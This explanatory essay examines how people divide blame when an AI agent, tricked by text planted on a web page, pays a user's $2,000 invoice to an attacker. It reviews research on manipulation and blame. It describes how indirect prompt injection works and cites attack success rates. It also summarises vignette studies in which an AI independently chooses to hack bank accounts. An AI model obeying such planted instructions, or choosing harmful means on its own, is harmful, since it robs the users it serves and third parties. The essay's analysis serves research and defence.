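# How people assign blame when an AI agent is tricked into harming its user

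## A tricked AI agent, the parties involved and what blame means

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for a person, such as browsing, paying bills or sending mail. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $2,000. The agent opens a web page to find the supplier's bank details. An attacker has planted text on that page, meant for software to read, where a human visitor would probably miss it. The agent treats the text as part of its instructions and sends the $2,000 to the attacker's account. A week later, the supplier writes to ask why it hasn't been paid.

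People who hear this story will disagree about whose fault it was. The attacker stole the money, but the agent made the payment. The user had handed over the task and stopped watching. A company had offered the agent to the public as able to pay bills, and that company or another had built the language model inside it. Psychologists have long studied how people divide blame among humans, and in recent years they have added machines to their scenarios. But no published experiment seems to include all the parties of the invoice case in one scenario, so much of what we can say about it is inference from similar cases.

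### How text on a web page becomes an instruction

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues in which twenty researchers tried to break working agents, uses "AI agent" to mean a system "able to plan and take actions to execute goals over multiple iterations". Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. A browsing agent works inside the user's own browser and makes the clicks and keystrokes the user would otherwise make, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

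To find a supplier's bank details, such an agent has to read material that strangers wrote. In prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, an attacker plants text in that material so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

Prompt injection works because a language model does not separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types commands into a form on a website and the database behind the site runs them. Programmers learned to stop this by marking whatever a visitor types as data, which the database engine can then never run as a command. A language model instead receives the user's request and the contents of the web page as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word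 or piece of a word) from all of it.

Developers try to train the missing distinction into their models. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the sources from which a model may receive instructions (the company's safety policies, the product's developers, the user, material found online) and describes training that teaches the model to prioritize the most trusted source. David C regards all such methods as overlaying a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is tricked into acting for someone with lower privileges. The invoice case fits this description because the user gave the agent the power to pay, and the attacker, who had no such power, used planted text to make the agent use it.

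Few successful attacks are on public record, despite the alarm about them. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first on its list of language-model risks for the third time running. Yet *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says that security teams fight these attacks hard, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the same explanation would fit almost any low count. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) does document attempts, describing real websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

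People disagree about whether prompt injection can be fully prevented. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it, like scams aimed at humans, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Test results have improved considerably since then. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 5 model failed in all 129 of its browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a broader test, attackers who had fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time against attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of the time against attacks hidden in content that agents process, as in the invoice case. OpenAI has since described its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6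 Sol.

A score of zero in 129 is impressive, but the true success rate could still be around 2%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks. Real attackers also adapt to whatever defences they meet, and they can plant the same text on a great many pages with little effort. When assigning blame, it is safest to assume that a developer in late 2026 can make such attacks rare but knows they are still possible.

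### Who was involved, and what each could have done

The table takes the simplest version of the invoice case, in which the agent paid without first asking the user to confirm.

| Party | What it had to go on | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The whole plan | Left other people's money alone |
| AI agent | The request and the page's text, with no reliable way to tell whose words were whose | Stopped, or asked the user before paying an unfamiliar account |
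| User | That the agent could make payments; perhaps a general warning about risks; nothing about this page | Paid by hand |
| Deployer (the company that offers the agent) | That such attacks happen and that no defence is complete; nothing about this page | Required confirmation, capped payments, restricted who could receive them |
| Developer (the company that built the model) | How often the model failed in tests | Trained it further, warned deployers about what remained |

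The deployer and developer are often one company, as with OpenAI's own browser agent. When they are separate companies, the public may not notice. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment with mock jurors on harms from AI, give the example of Microsoft building its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. They leave the division of fault between two such companies out of their study, reasoning that the companies can settle it by contract. The invoice case could also involve other parties, such as the bank that let the transfer through and the owner of the web page, if the attacker had slipped the text into somebody else's site.

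The word "operator" has more than one meaning in this literature. Older research on human-machine teams uses it for the human in charge of a machine, and Shapira and colleagues still use "human operator" for the person who sets up an agent and can revoke its permissions. In the AI industry, an operator is often the company that builds a product on a model and offers it to users. In the invoice case, "the operator should have been more careful" therefore blames the victim if "operator" has the older meaning, and the deployer if it has the industry one.

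### Blame, causal responsibility and liability

Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault for a harm. Causal responsibility is a judgment of how much someone's conduct contributed to the outcome, and it need not involve fault. The user's request helped cause the loss, because the agent would never have opened the page without it. The supplier also helped cause the loss by sending an invoice, but nobody would blame the supplier for that.

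Participants in experiments also distinguish between causing a harm and being to blame for it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told one group a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts because a user instructed it to make money that way. On scales from 0 to 100, the group gave the AI an average of 62.2 for causing the losses but 47.4 for blame. The user's averages were closer together, at 82 for causing the losses and 86.7 for blame. So people may agree that the agent in the invoice case caused the loss but still hesitate to blame it.

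Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm, and either liability or blame can exist without the other. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, gives the example of a food-plant manager who follows every safety precaution but is still liable for tainted meat, because the law imposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault. People also blame each other daily for selfishness and rudeness that carry no legal liability. An AI agent can be blamed, but it cannot be liable under current American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. It is not a legal person, so it "cannot be a defendant", in the words of Nguyen and colleagues, and a human or a company must bear whatever a court orders.

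The concepts still depend on each other. A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often decide such questions by common sense, which makes lay intuitions about causes relevant to the law. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" interchangeably with the fault that a jury finds, so their percentages measure something closer to legal fault than Carro and Lagnado's ratings do.

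### From a bad event to a judgment of blame

An influential account of how people arrive at blame is the Path Model, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, built on the idea that blame needs a target and grounds. Someone can be angry at the weather. Someone can call an act wrong and decline to explain why. But whoever blames a person owes others an account of what that person did to deserve it, and the steps of the model supply the material for such an account:

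1. The observer notices an event that violates a norm.
2. The observer asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame.
3. If somebody did, the observer asks whether that actor brought the event about intentionally.
4. If the answer is yes, the observer considers the actor's reasons. Self-defence can reduce blame almost to nothing, and greed or revenge increases it.
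5. If the answer is no, the observer considers whether the actor should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the actor could have (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it. Blame for an unintended harm requires obligation and capacity together.

Malle and colleagues claim that the division after the third step is new. Earlier theories agreed that intention increases blame, but in the Path Model it also changes what observers look for next. They want to know why a thief stole, or what a careless driver could have seen. Observers follow the steps in order by default, but they can skip a step when they already have the information. After a school shooting, for example, they don't need to ask whether the killer acted intentionally.

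The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Many studies show that intention matters and that people, including children from the age of four, blame an actor more when the actor could have foreseen the harm. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence on obligation is sparse, because most experimenters write stories in which the duty is obvious. They do cite a finding that people higher in a hierarchy get more blame for bad outcomes they failed to prevent. The shortage of evidence is a problem for the invoice case, where the duties of users and AI companies towards each other are new and unsettled.

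The attacker caused the loss intentionally and for gain, so the model predicts near-maximum blame. Because the loss was intentional, people don't need to consider what the attacker should have foreseen.

The agent raises a difficulty at the second step, before intention comes up. For Malle and colleagues, being the first or last cause of a harm is not enough to make something a candidate for blame. The norm must also apply to it because of its role, and it must be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its conduct to them. Infants can't do this, so people do not blame them. A language model can state the rule against giving away a client's money and usually acts in line with it, but people disagree about whether that amounts to understanding. Shapira and colleagues decline to treat their agents as moral actors and reserve "responsibility" for humans and institutions. An observer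 who does consider the agent a candidate for blame will probably judge the loss unintended, since the agent made the payment on purpose but not as a theft. The agent's obligation to prevent the loss then looks strong, because it was working for the user, but its capacity to do so looks doubtful, given how language models process text.

The user helped to cause the loss but did not intend it. People have some obligation to look after their own money, though this duty is unusual because the person who owes it is also the one harmed by breaching it. The user's capacity to prevent the loss depends on the details. OpenAI advises users to keep agents logged out of websites when possible, give them narrow tasks and read confirmation requests carefully. Paying one invoice is already a narrow task and usually requires a login, so only the advice about confirmation requests would have helped, and in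 the simplest version of the case the agent did not show one.

If the agent had shown a confirmation screen with the wrong account number and the user had clicked "yes", many observers would think the user had much more capacity to prevent the harm. It may take little to change their judgment. In an experiment that Malle and colleagues cite, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the fact that the driver could have worn a seat belt. But a confirmation screen may not give the user much real capacity. The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the rush to deploy agents, warns that people who must approve an agent's steps under time pressure come to trust the machine too readily and grow tired of being asked.

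The model may not fit the user well, because the user is also the victim. Replying to Malle and colleagues in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, Niemi and Young (2014) wrote that the cases they had studied may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Theft through software is very different from rape, and the same exception may not apply. Still, their reply is a reason not to assume that observers will assess the user's duties and opportunities as dispassionately as the model's steps imply.

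The deployer's part in causing the loss is less visible than the agent's, but its obligation is the clearest of any party apart from the attacker, because it invited people to trust the agent with payments. If no one can make a language model immune to planted text, the deployer lacked the capacity to guarantee that this attack would fail, which may lessen its blame. But a deployer that knows this could foresee that some attack would eventually succeed, and Malle and colleagues note that knowledge of a risk can itself create a duty to take special care. The deployer also had means of prevention that do not depend on the model's judgment. David C recommends ordinary, non-AI controls on what the system may do, and passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under that rule, the agent could have read the attacker's page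 but could not have paid anyone because of it. OWASP, as Coker reports, similarly advises assuming that someone will get past the model's defences and limiting the damage in advance. Observers who know that such measures exist have grounds to blame a deployer that left them out, while those who have never heard of them may see the deployer only as a victim of fraud.

The developer is further removed from the harm. It knew from its own tests how likely the attack was to succeed, and it could have lowered that likelihood by training the model better. But if another company deployed the model, the developer did not decide whether the agent could move money unsupervised. Researchers can use the Path Model to choose which facts to vary, which in the invoice case would be how much the companies knew and which safeguards they could have added. The model gives no rule for converting these facts into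 an amount of blame.

### When blame comes first

The Path Model describes an observer who gathers information and then judges. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, another reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that blame also shapes what people see as the cause. Alicke had already made that idea central to the culpable control model. In this model, people assess whether the actor chose the behaviour freely, whether the behaviour produced the harm, and whether the actor wanted and foresaw the harm. Each of these concerns a kind of control and comes in degrees. The two models largely agree up to this point. But in Alicke's model, observers also react at once, often without much awareness, to the people in the story, including to their reputation or attractiveness, which have no bearing on control. A negative reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which observers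 exaggerate how much control the disliked person had, accept weaker evidence, or look for facts that support the verdict they already favour. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) more bluntly calls blame an automatic judgment for which people then revise their standards of evidence.

In Alicke's model, someone who thinks it foolish to let software near a bank account will tend to conclude that the user could have seen the theft coming, while someone who resents large technology companies will tend to conclude that the deployer could have stopped it. Both will sincerely say that they judged from the facts. Malle and colleagues differ partly in emphasis, since they also accept that emotion and motivation play a part in blame. An experiment could test the difference by keeping the payment, the planted text and the safeguards constant and changing only what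 the invoice was for, such as school books in one version and an illegal drug in another. If participants said that the drug buyer had more control over the theft, Alicke's model would explain the result more easily than theirs.

### Two ways to measure blame

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented case and rate the parties in it. Researchers randomly assign them to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation, so a difference in average ratings between the groups must come from that detail or from chance. The method is cheap and isolates causes well, but participants judge strangers from a short description, are told the facts rather than having to work them out, and have nothing at stake.

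Researchers can ask for blame ratings in two ways. Carro and Lagnado use separate ratings, where participants rate each party from 0 to 100. Nguyen and colleagues use divided shares, where participants first say whether each party was at fault at all, then assign percentages that must total 100. Separate ratings let participants blame two parties fully for the same harm, which people often want to do. In the hacking story, the average blame ratings for the AI and the human add up to 134. Divided shares resemble the percentages a jury has to assign when a court splits the damages.

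The same opinion can look quite different in the two formats. Suppose a participant in the invoice case, using separate scales, would rate the attacker's blame at 100, the deployer's at 50, and the user's and the agent's at 25 each. If the participant keeps these proportions when dividing shares, the attacker gets 50%, the deployer 25%, and the user and agent 12.5% each. Suppose the researcher then adds the developer to the list, and the participant thinks it as blameworthy as the deployer. The other four ratings on the separate scales stay the same, but the attacker's share drops to 40% and the user's to 10%. A careless reader of the shares might conclude that mentioning the developer had made people more lenient toward the attacker.

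Shares also don't show how much blame a participant assigns in total. A stern participant and a lenient one whose ratings are all half as high produce identical percentages. When a study leaves a party out, the other parties' shares grow. Suppose the questionnaire asks only about the deployer, the user and the agent, because the attacker's guilt seems too obvious to measure. The same participant now gives the deployer 50% and the user 25%, which is double the user's earlier share, even though the participant blames the user no more than before.

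## How a manipulator's intention changes blame for the one manipulated

The agent in the invoice case did harm because someone else arranged it. Psychologists have studied the human version of this, in which one person sets things up so that another does something wrong. The manipulated person usually never learns of the plan, so these experiments are a useful comparison for an agent that reads planted text.

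### The famine experiments

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) gave 78 American participants a story about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. The government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, and the cities go hungry. Industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a nearby village has food to spare. They raid the village, steal the food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government causes the famine on purpose so that the workers will attack and start a war. In the other, it destroys the machinery and food by mistake.

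Participants blamed the workers less when the government had plotted the attack than when the famine was an accident, even though the workers in both versions were equally hungry, heard the same news and knew nothing of any plot. Agreement that the workers should be blamed averaged 4.35 for the plot and 5.32 for the accident, while agreement that the government should be blamed averaged 6.27 for the plot and 5.05 for the accident.

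In Study 2, with 334 participants, the government always plotted an attack on the village of Shaki. The workers attacked either Shaki or a village on the other side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they did what the government had planned (3.89 versus 4.27), although the killing was equally bad. Blame for the government hardly differed. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the first one, because only this study tested it and a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in 24 if matching the plan made no real difference. The basic effect of the plot appeared again in every later study.

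Phillips and Shaw used the remaining studies to investigate why the plot matters. They suspected that readers see the plotters as controlling the workers from a distance. In Study 3, 123 participants also rated their agreement with statements such as "The government made the workers attack the village." Participants agreed more when the famine was deliberate (5.02 against 3.98). The plot lowered blame for the workers by 0.85 points, or by 0.58 after statistically controlling for these ratings.

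In Study 4, Phillips and Shaw tested a rival explanation, that people have a fixed amount of blame to assign, so blaming the government more means blaming the workers less. They added three new stories and asked participants how wrongly the plotter had acted. Participants judged deliberate plotters much more harshly, but these ratings did not account for their leniency toward the person manipulated. Ratings of whether the plotter "made" the person do it accounted for part of that leniency. The pattern held in a group of 189 people and again in a group of 405. If it carries over to the invoice case, people who excuse the agent because of the attacker won't necessarily change how much they blame the user or the deployer.

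Study 5, with 300 participants, found no sign that a manipulator's intention matters simply because readers imagine a deliberate famine as a worse one. People gave similar ratings to the statement that the situation had caused the attack, whether or not anyone had created the situation on purpose. Their ratings of whether the plotter had made the person act still differed widely between the two cases, at 5.27 against 3.51.

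The effect of the plot is therefore well supported, but the explanation for it is less secure. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, point out that Phillips and Shaw did not measure perceived control directly. They also avoid Phillips and Shaw's kind of statistical argument in their own work, because moral judgments can change causal judgments as well as the reverse. Someone who already feels sorry for the workers may say that the government made them do it, much as Alicke's account of blame would predict. Phillips and Shaw tested this reverse order in Study 3 and rejected it, but only narrowly, and their preferred order passed the same test almost as narrowly.

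### What the manipulator has to intend

Deliberate manipulation differs from an accident in many ways at once. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated these differences in seven experiments with 480 participants each. In one of their six stories, a tourist on top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table into Cedric, who is sitting opposite him and dies. In the version furthest from manipulation, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee.

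In the table, this story represents all six. The scores, from 1 to 7, combine ratings of the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role. His own state of mind changes from row to row, so scores are best compared within each row.

| What is added to the tourist's part | What the businessman does | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a person and not a pigeon | Jumps up by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
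| Dropping the nut on purpose | Jumps up on purpose, foreseeing nothing | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| Foreseeing that the businessman will jump | Jumps up, foreseeing Cedric's death | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Wanting the businessman to jump | Jumps up to kill Cedric | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Wanting Cedric to die | Jumps up to kill Cedric | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Using a drug that creates the wish to kill | Jumps up to kill Cedric | 5.42 | 3.63 |

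Only the last three additions reliably reduced the businessman's responsibility, and the drug reduced it far more than the other two. Murray and Lombrozo call the drug's effect "bypassing", meaning that the manipulator goes around the person's normal reasoning and desires. An ordinary schemer instead changes the person's surroundings and lets him draw his own conclusions. Bypassing cut ratings of the businessman's free will from 5.23 to 2.78. The famine plot worked through the workers' surroundings, so it makes sense that it reduced blame less.

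Murray and Lombrozo also found an effect in the opposite direction. A tourist who only wanted to fluster the businessman received a lower score when the businessman meant to kill Cedric (5.13) than when he merely foresaw the death (5.74). Control can't explain this, because the businessman cannot have controlled what the tourist had already done. Perhaps each person gets a little less of the responsibility whenever two people want the same outcome, which could also explain some of the effect in the famine studies. The manipulator's intention had a clearly larger effect on the manipulated person's score than the reverse only where there was bypassing.

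Their explanation is that people consider how firmly an outcome depends on each person's intentions. Someone set on an outcome will usually find another way if the first attempt fails, so the outcome depends less on whoever carried it out. If a thief would have sent the user a fake invoice had the planted text failed, the loss depends less on the agent. This is less true of a thief who scatters text across the web and hopes it works, because that thief isn't set on taking this particular user's money.

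### Losing control without a manipulator

People can also lose control without anyone intending it. In one of Martin and Cushman's stories, a doctor has two treatments for a patient with hearing problems, and would get a prestigious publication if the patient failed to recover. In one version, the doctor freely chooses the better treatment. In the other, the doctor has to use it because the patient is allergic to the alternative. The treatment fails in both versions.

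Across this and three similar stories, participants assigned more punishment to people who had a choice than to people who were forced (2.93 against 2.43 on a 9-point scale), even though those with a choice had used it to do the right thing. In a second experiment, participants also saw people with a choice as more of a cause of the harm, but not as intending it significantly more. The differences are small, and "forced" here means that an option disappeared, not that anyone threatened the doctor.

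Judgments of character showed the opposite pattern, as participants thought better of people who had chosen the good option than of those who had to take it. Martin and Cushman suggest that people punish to change behaviour, which is pointless when the behaviour was out of someone's control, but judge character to decide whom to deal with in future. The user in the invoice case might excuse the agent for the theft but still refuse to let it pay another bill.

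### Instigators who act through others

Participants in the studies so far blamed the manipulator, but other experiments suggest that a person can escape some blame by having someone else do the harm. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) told 518 Kentucky residents about a company with a cancer drug that sold for $3 a pill. The company either raised the price to $9 itself or sold the rights to a smaller company, which then did the same. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the company's conduct as more unethical when it raised the price itself (7.45) than when it sold the rights (5.85).

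Part of the reason for the leniency is doubt about what the seller knew. The rating was 6.35 when the story said that the seller knew what the buyer would do, and 6.62 when a contract let the seller dictate the price, so some leniency remained even then. When 43 other participants rated all the versions side by side, they were more lenient only toward the seller who might not have known. Suggesting that the seller might have wanted to avoid bad press also made participants harsher. Paharia and colleagues conclude that the leniency is a bias that people correct when they compare the cases.

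Economists have found a similar effect with real money. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) reports that observers punished players less for keeping money from a poorer player if an intermediary took part, even a completely passive one. In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, Hill (2015) objects that such games measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through unequal splits of money. Using an intermediary can also backfire. When Garofalo and Rott let a spokesperson announce an unfair split, receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more, apparently because the spokesperson's expressions of regret looked like an attempt to shift blame.

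These findings are compatible with the famine studies they seem to contradict, because the two sets of studies made different comparisons. Phillips and Shaw always included an intermediary and varied whether the government meant the harm. Paharia and colleagues varied whether there was an intermediary, and often left the company's intentions unclear. Both results can hold in the invoice case. People might blame the attacker a little less than a thief who broke into the bank account directly, and also blame the agent less than if it had made the same payment with no attacker involved. I expect the reduction in the attacker's blame to be small, because planting text to steal money leaves little doubt about motive. A developer that sells its model to a careless deployer is more like the drug company, since it is often unclear what the developer knew.

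Other evidence concerns how people compare the person who makes a decision with the one who carries it out. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues used a story based on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. On average, participants rated blame at 78.8 out of 100 for the company that made the decisions about the rig's installation, 60.8 for the company that installed it and 46.5 for its owner. When participants had to divide 100% of the blame between the three, the averages were 44%, 32% and 22%, close to the 42%, 33% and 25% that the separate ratings give when converted in proportion. However, the deciding company had also failed to trigger the rig's fail-safe, so its higher blame may not be due only to its having made the decisions.

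Gantman and colleagues suspect that people see those who carry out a decision partly as mechanisms. In another experiment, a chairman approved a profitable programme that either harmed or helped the environment, and a vice president carried it out. Participants held the chairman far more responsible for harm than for help (73 versus 29), a difference that some psychologists treat as a sign of moral judgment. The gap was much smaller for the vice president (64 versus 54). However, the harm in this experiment was a side effect, whereas the attacker in the invoice case wants the loss.

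An AI agent fits the role of implementer even better than a vice president does, but it is less obvious whose decision it implemented. The user decided to pay $2,000, and the attacker decided where the money went. Observers may attribute the decision to the user if they focus on the payment, but will attribute it to the attacker if they focus on the account number.

### Should the manipulator's intention matter?

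Philosophers disagree about whether a manipulator's intentions should change how much we blame the person manipulated. Phillips and Shaw describe two cases that Derk Pereboom compared. In one, a manipulator changes a man's environment in a way that causes him to commit murder. In the other, the environment happens to be that way, and he commits the same murder. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued that since the man's situation is the same in both cases, the manipulator's intentions don't affect whether he is responsible. On this view, the participants who blamed the workers less because of a plot were mistaken.

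The argument says that the two cases should get the same verdict, but not which verdict. Incompatibilists, who think that nobody can be morally responsible if prior causes and the laws of nature fix everything we do, use it to lower responsibility everywhere. Murray and Lombrozo set out their reasoning in two premises:

1. A person whom someone else manipulates into an act is not responsible for it.
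2. There is no relevant difference between such manipulation and ordinary causes that fix what a person does.

If both premises are true, nobody is responsible in a world where prior causes fix everything. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible in such a world, must reject one of the premises. They could reject the first and say that the workers are fully responsible, whether or not there was a plot. Murray and Lombrozo's findings give them a reason to reject the second instead. On average, people judged a manipulated murderer not responsible only when the manipulator had bypassed his reasoning. Ordinary causes work through a person's reasoning, so the second premise is false for the kind of manipulation that makes the first plausible.

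This reply works only if ordinary intuitions are a good guide to responsibility, which Greene and Cohen's argument calls into question. It also leaves the role of intention open, since a brain tumour can bypass someone's reasoning without intending anything. Murray and Lombrozo cite an experiment by Adam Feltz in which participants excused a man less when a tumour had "manipulated" him than when a person had. People seem to give some weight to the intention itself, though no survey can settle whether they should.

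Greene and Cohen's argument looks stronger when applied to software. Suppose the text telling the reader to send payment to a certain account was sample text that a careless web designer forgot to delete, rather than a thief's attack. If the wording is the same, the agent receives the same input and makes the same mistake. An engineer would find the same flaw in the agent in both cases, so if people blame it less when a thief wrote the text, they are probably responding to the thief.

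### From workers to software

The famine studies seem to suggest that people will blame a tricked agent less, because it did exactly what the attacker planned, as the workers did when they raided Shaki. If the agent had garbled the planted text and paid a third account instead of the one the attacker intended, Study 2 suggests that people would blame it slightly more.

How much less people blame a manipulated agent may depend on whether they think prompt injection bypasses its reasoning. A page with false bank details resembles an ordinary con, in which the victim reasons from false information. Text that replaces the user's instructions with the attacker's is more like drugging someone's coffee. Both descriptions are reasonable for a language model, which has no separate channel for commands. In Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, ratings for the two kinds of manipulation differed by almost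 two points on a seven-point scale. Readers might therefore sympathize more with an agent if a news report says it was "hijacked" than if it says the agent was "fooled", although nobody seems to have tested this.

But the workers and the businessman had their own reasons for acting. The workers were hungry and knew that they were killing people. A plot partly excuses someone who knowingly did wrong, but the agent did not knowingly help a thief. The evidence suggests that manipulation matters less in such cases. In Murray and Lombrozo's last two experiments, the manipulator's extra intention or use of bypassing made no significant difference when the other person foresaw the death but did not intend it. Their first experiment also put animals, objects and robots in the manipulated role. Full manipulation lowered responsibility ratings by 2.21 points for humans but only 0.55 for the nonhumans,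 perhaps because their ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. Ratings of AI systems may have more room to fall, since participants gave the AI in Carro and Lagnado's hacking story a middling amount of blame.

The agent's job raises a different problem. Nobody had asked the workers to watch out for government plots. An agent that reads strangers' web pages while holding the user's money is supposed to ignore instructions from strangers, and people may judge it more as they would judge a guard whom a burglar talked into opening the door. The burglar's intention is then a poor excuse, since burglars are the reason for having a guard. (The law has its own rules on when an intervening crime excuses someone who failed to prevent it.)

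Phillips and Shaw describe a similar case from an older experiment by Lagnado and Channon, in which a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call. Participants did not blame the centre any less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw's explanation is that the wife planned for her husband to die but did not plan for the centre to ignore her. That may fully explain the result, but the centre also had a duty to answer, and people may not accept a murderer's intentions as an excuse for neglecting it. In the invoice case, the manipulator planned the agent's act, and the agent had a duty to resist such plans. The first explanation therefore predicts that the manipulator's intention will reduce blame for the agent, while the second predicts that it won't.

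## When people blame the AI and its maker

Most of the experiments on manipulation use a human as the tricked agent. They help to predict how an attacker's intention affects blame, but not how much people blame an AI, or how they weigh its blame against that of the person who gave it a task and the company that built it. Carro and Lagnado's studies are the closest to the invoice case, because all five vary one story about an AI, a user and stolen money.

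### An AI that robs a bank

In the simplest version, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning crime. The AI considers its options, chooses hacking, and breaks into hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its customers millions. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 out of 100 on average, and Henry's at 45.0. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the loss (67.9 against 38.1). When participants explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

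Study 2 varied how much the AI decided for itself, and 52 to 56 people read each version. In the version described earlier, where Henry ordered the AI to break into the bank, the result reversed and he got more blame than the AI (86.7 versus 47.4). When he asked only for money, the AI again got more blame than he did. In another version, he asked for nothing but told the AI about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign. The AI decided by itself that wealth would bring influence and that hacking would bring wealth.

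Participants blamed the AI no more for choosing both the goal and the crime (73.2) than for choosing only the crime (73.7). Blame seems to depend on who chose the harmful act, and any further independence adds little. Oddly, participants also blamed Henry as much for talking about his ambitions (49.4) as for asking for money (49.7). Perhaps some participants pick the middle of the scale when they can't tell whether someone did anything wrong. If so, a rating near 50 for the user in the invoice case would not mean that people think the user is half guilty.

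The table shows the average blame in every version. Different people rated each one.

| What happens | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses hacking (Study 1) | 45.0 | 78.4 | |
| The same, with Henry's political plans added (Study 2) | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| Henry mentions his plans, AI chooses goal and hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| Henry orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
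| AI orders the hacking, Henry does it | 87.1 | 57.3 | |
| AI asks for money, Henry chooses hacking | 93.9 | 25.9 | |
| Henry orders the hacking, developer ignored a warning from its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Henry asks for money, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Henry orders the hacking, story splits the AI in two | 92.9 | 48.1 (language model), 49.7 (action-taking tool) | |
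| Henry asks for money, story splits the AI in two | 28.2 | 69.9 (language model), 79.3 (action-taking tool) | |

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Henry's blame rating was 87.1 when he obeyed an order to rob the bank, almost identical to his rating for giving one. When the AI asked only for money and Henry chose to hack the bank, his rating was 93.9, which was 20 points higher than the rating for an AI that made the same choice in Study 2.

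People therefore seem to put more of the blame on the human or the AI if only that one chose the crime. If one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, people seem to blame the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an obedient AI as having little freedom to refuse, while a human who obeys could have said no. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had. It also doesn't explain why an AI that chose its own goal got no more blame than one that chose only the means.

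### Adding the developer and taking the AI apart

In Study 4, participants also judged the company that developed the AI. In one version, Henry ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could find ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants blamed Henry most (87.5), followed by the developer (77.8), and blamed the AI that broke in far less. They also rated the developer as better able than Henry to foresee the loss (80.8 against 71.3), even though Henry wanted it to happen.

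In the other version, Henry asks only for money and the developer has failed to test the system to current standards. The developer gets the most blame (82.2), ahead of the AI (68.5) and Henry (36.4). Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring a known danger and for failing to look for one. A company that sells a payment agent in late 2026 usually resembles the developer that knew of the danger, since its own tests will have shown some attacks succeeding. But the developer in Carro and Lagnado's study either had a bad motive or fell short of professional standards. The study did not cover a company that had worked hard on the problem, published the remaining failure rate and warned its customers.

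More surprisingly, people blame Henry less than in Study 2, where no developer appeared (36.4 against 49.7), even though this version of the story adds a reason to blame him. He leaves the AI running while he shops for groceries, although the developer expects users to supervise it constantly. If this result carries over to the invoice case, people who learn that the deployer left out a safeguard may largely forgive the user for not watching. The comparison is fragile, though, because it is between two experiments whose participants differed by about nine years in average age. A gap this large would also appear by chance about one time in 23 if the change to the story made no difference.

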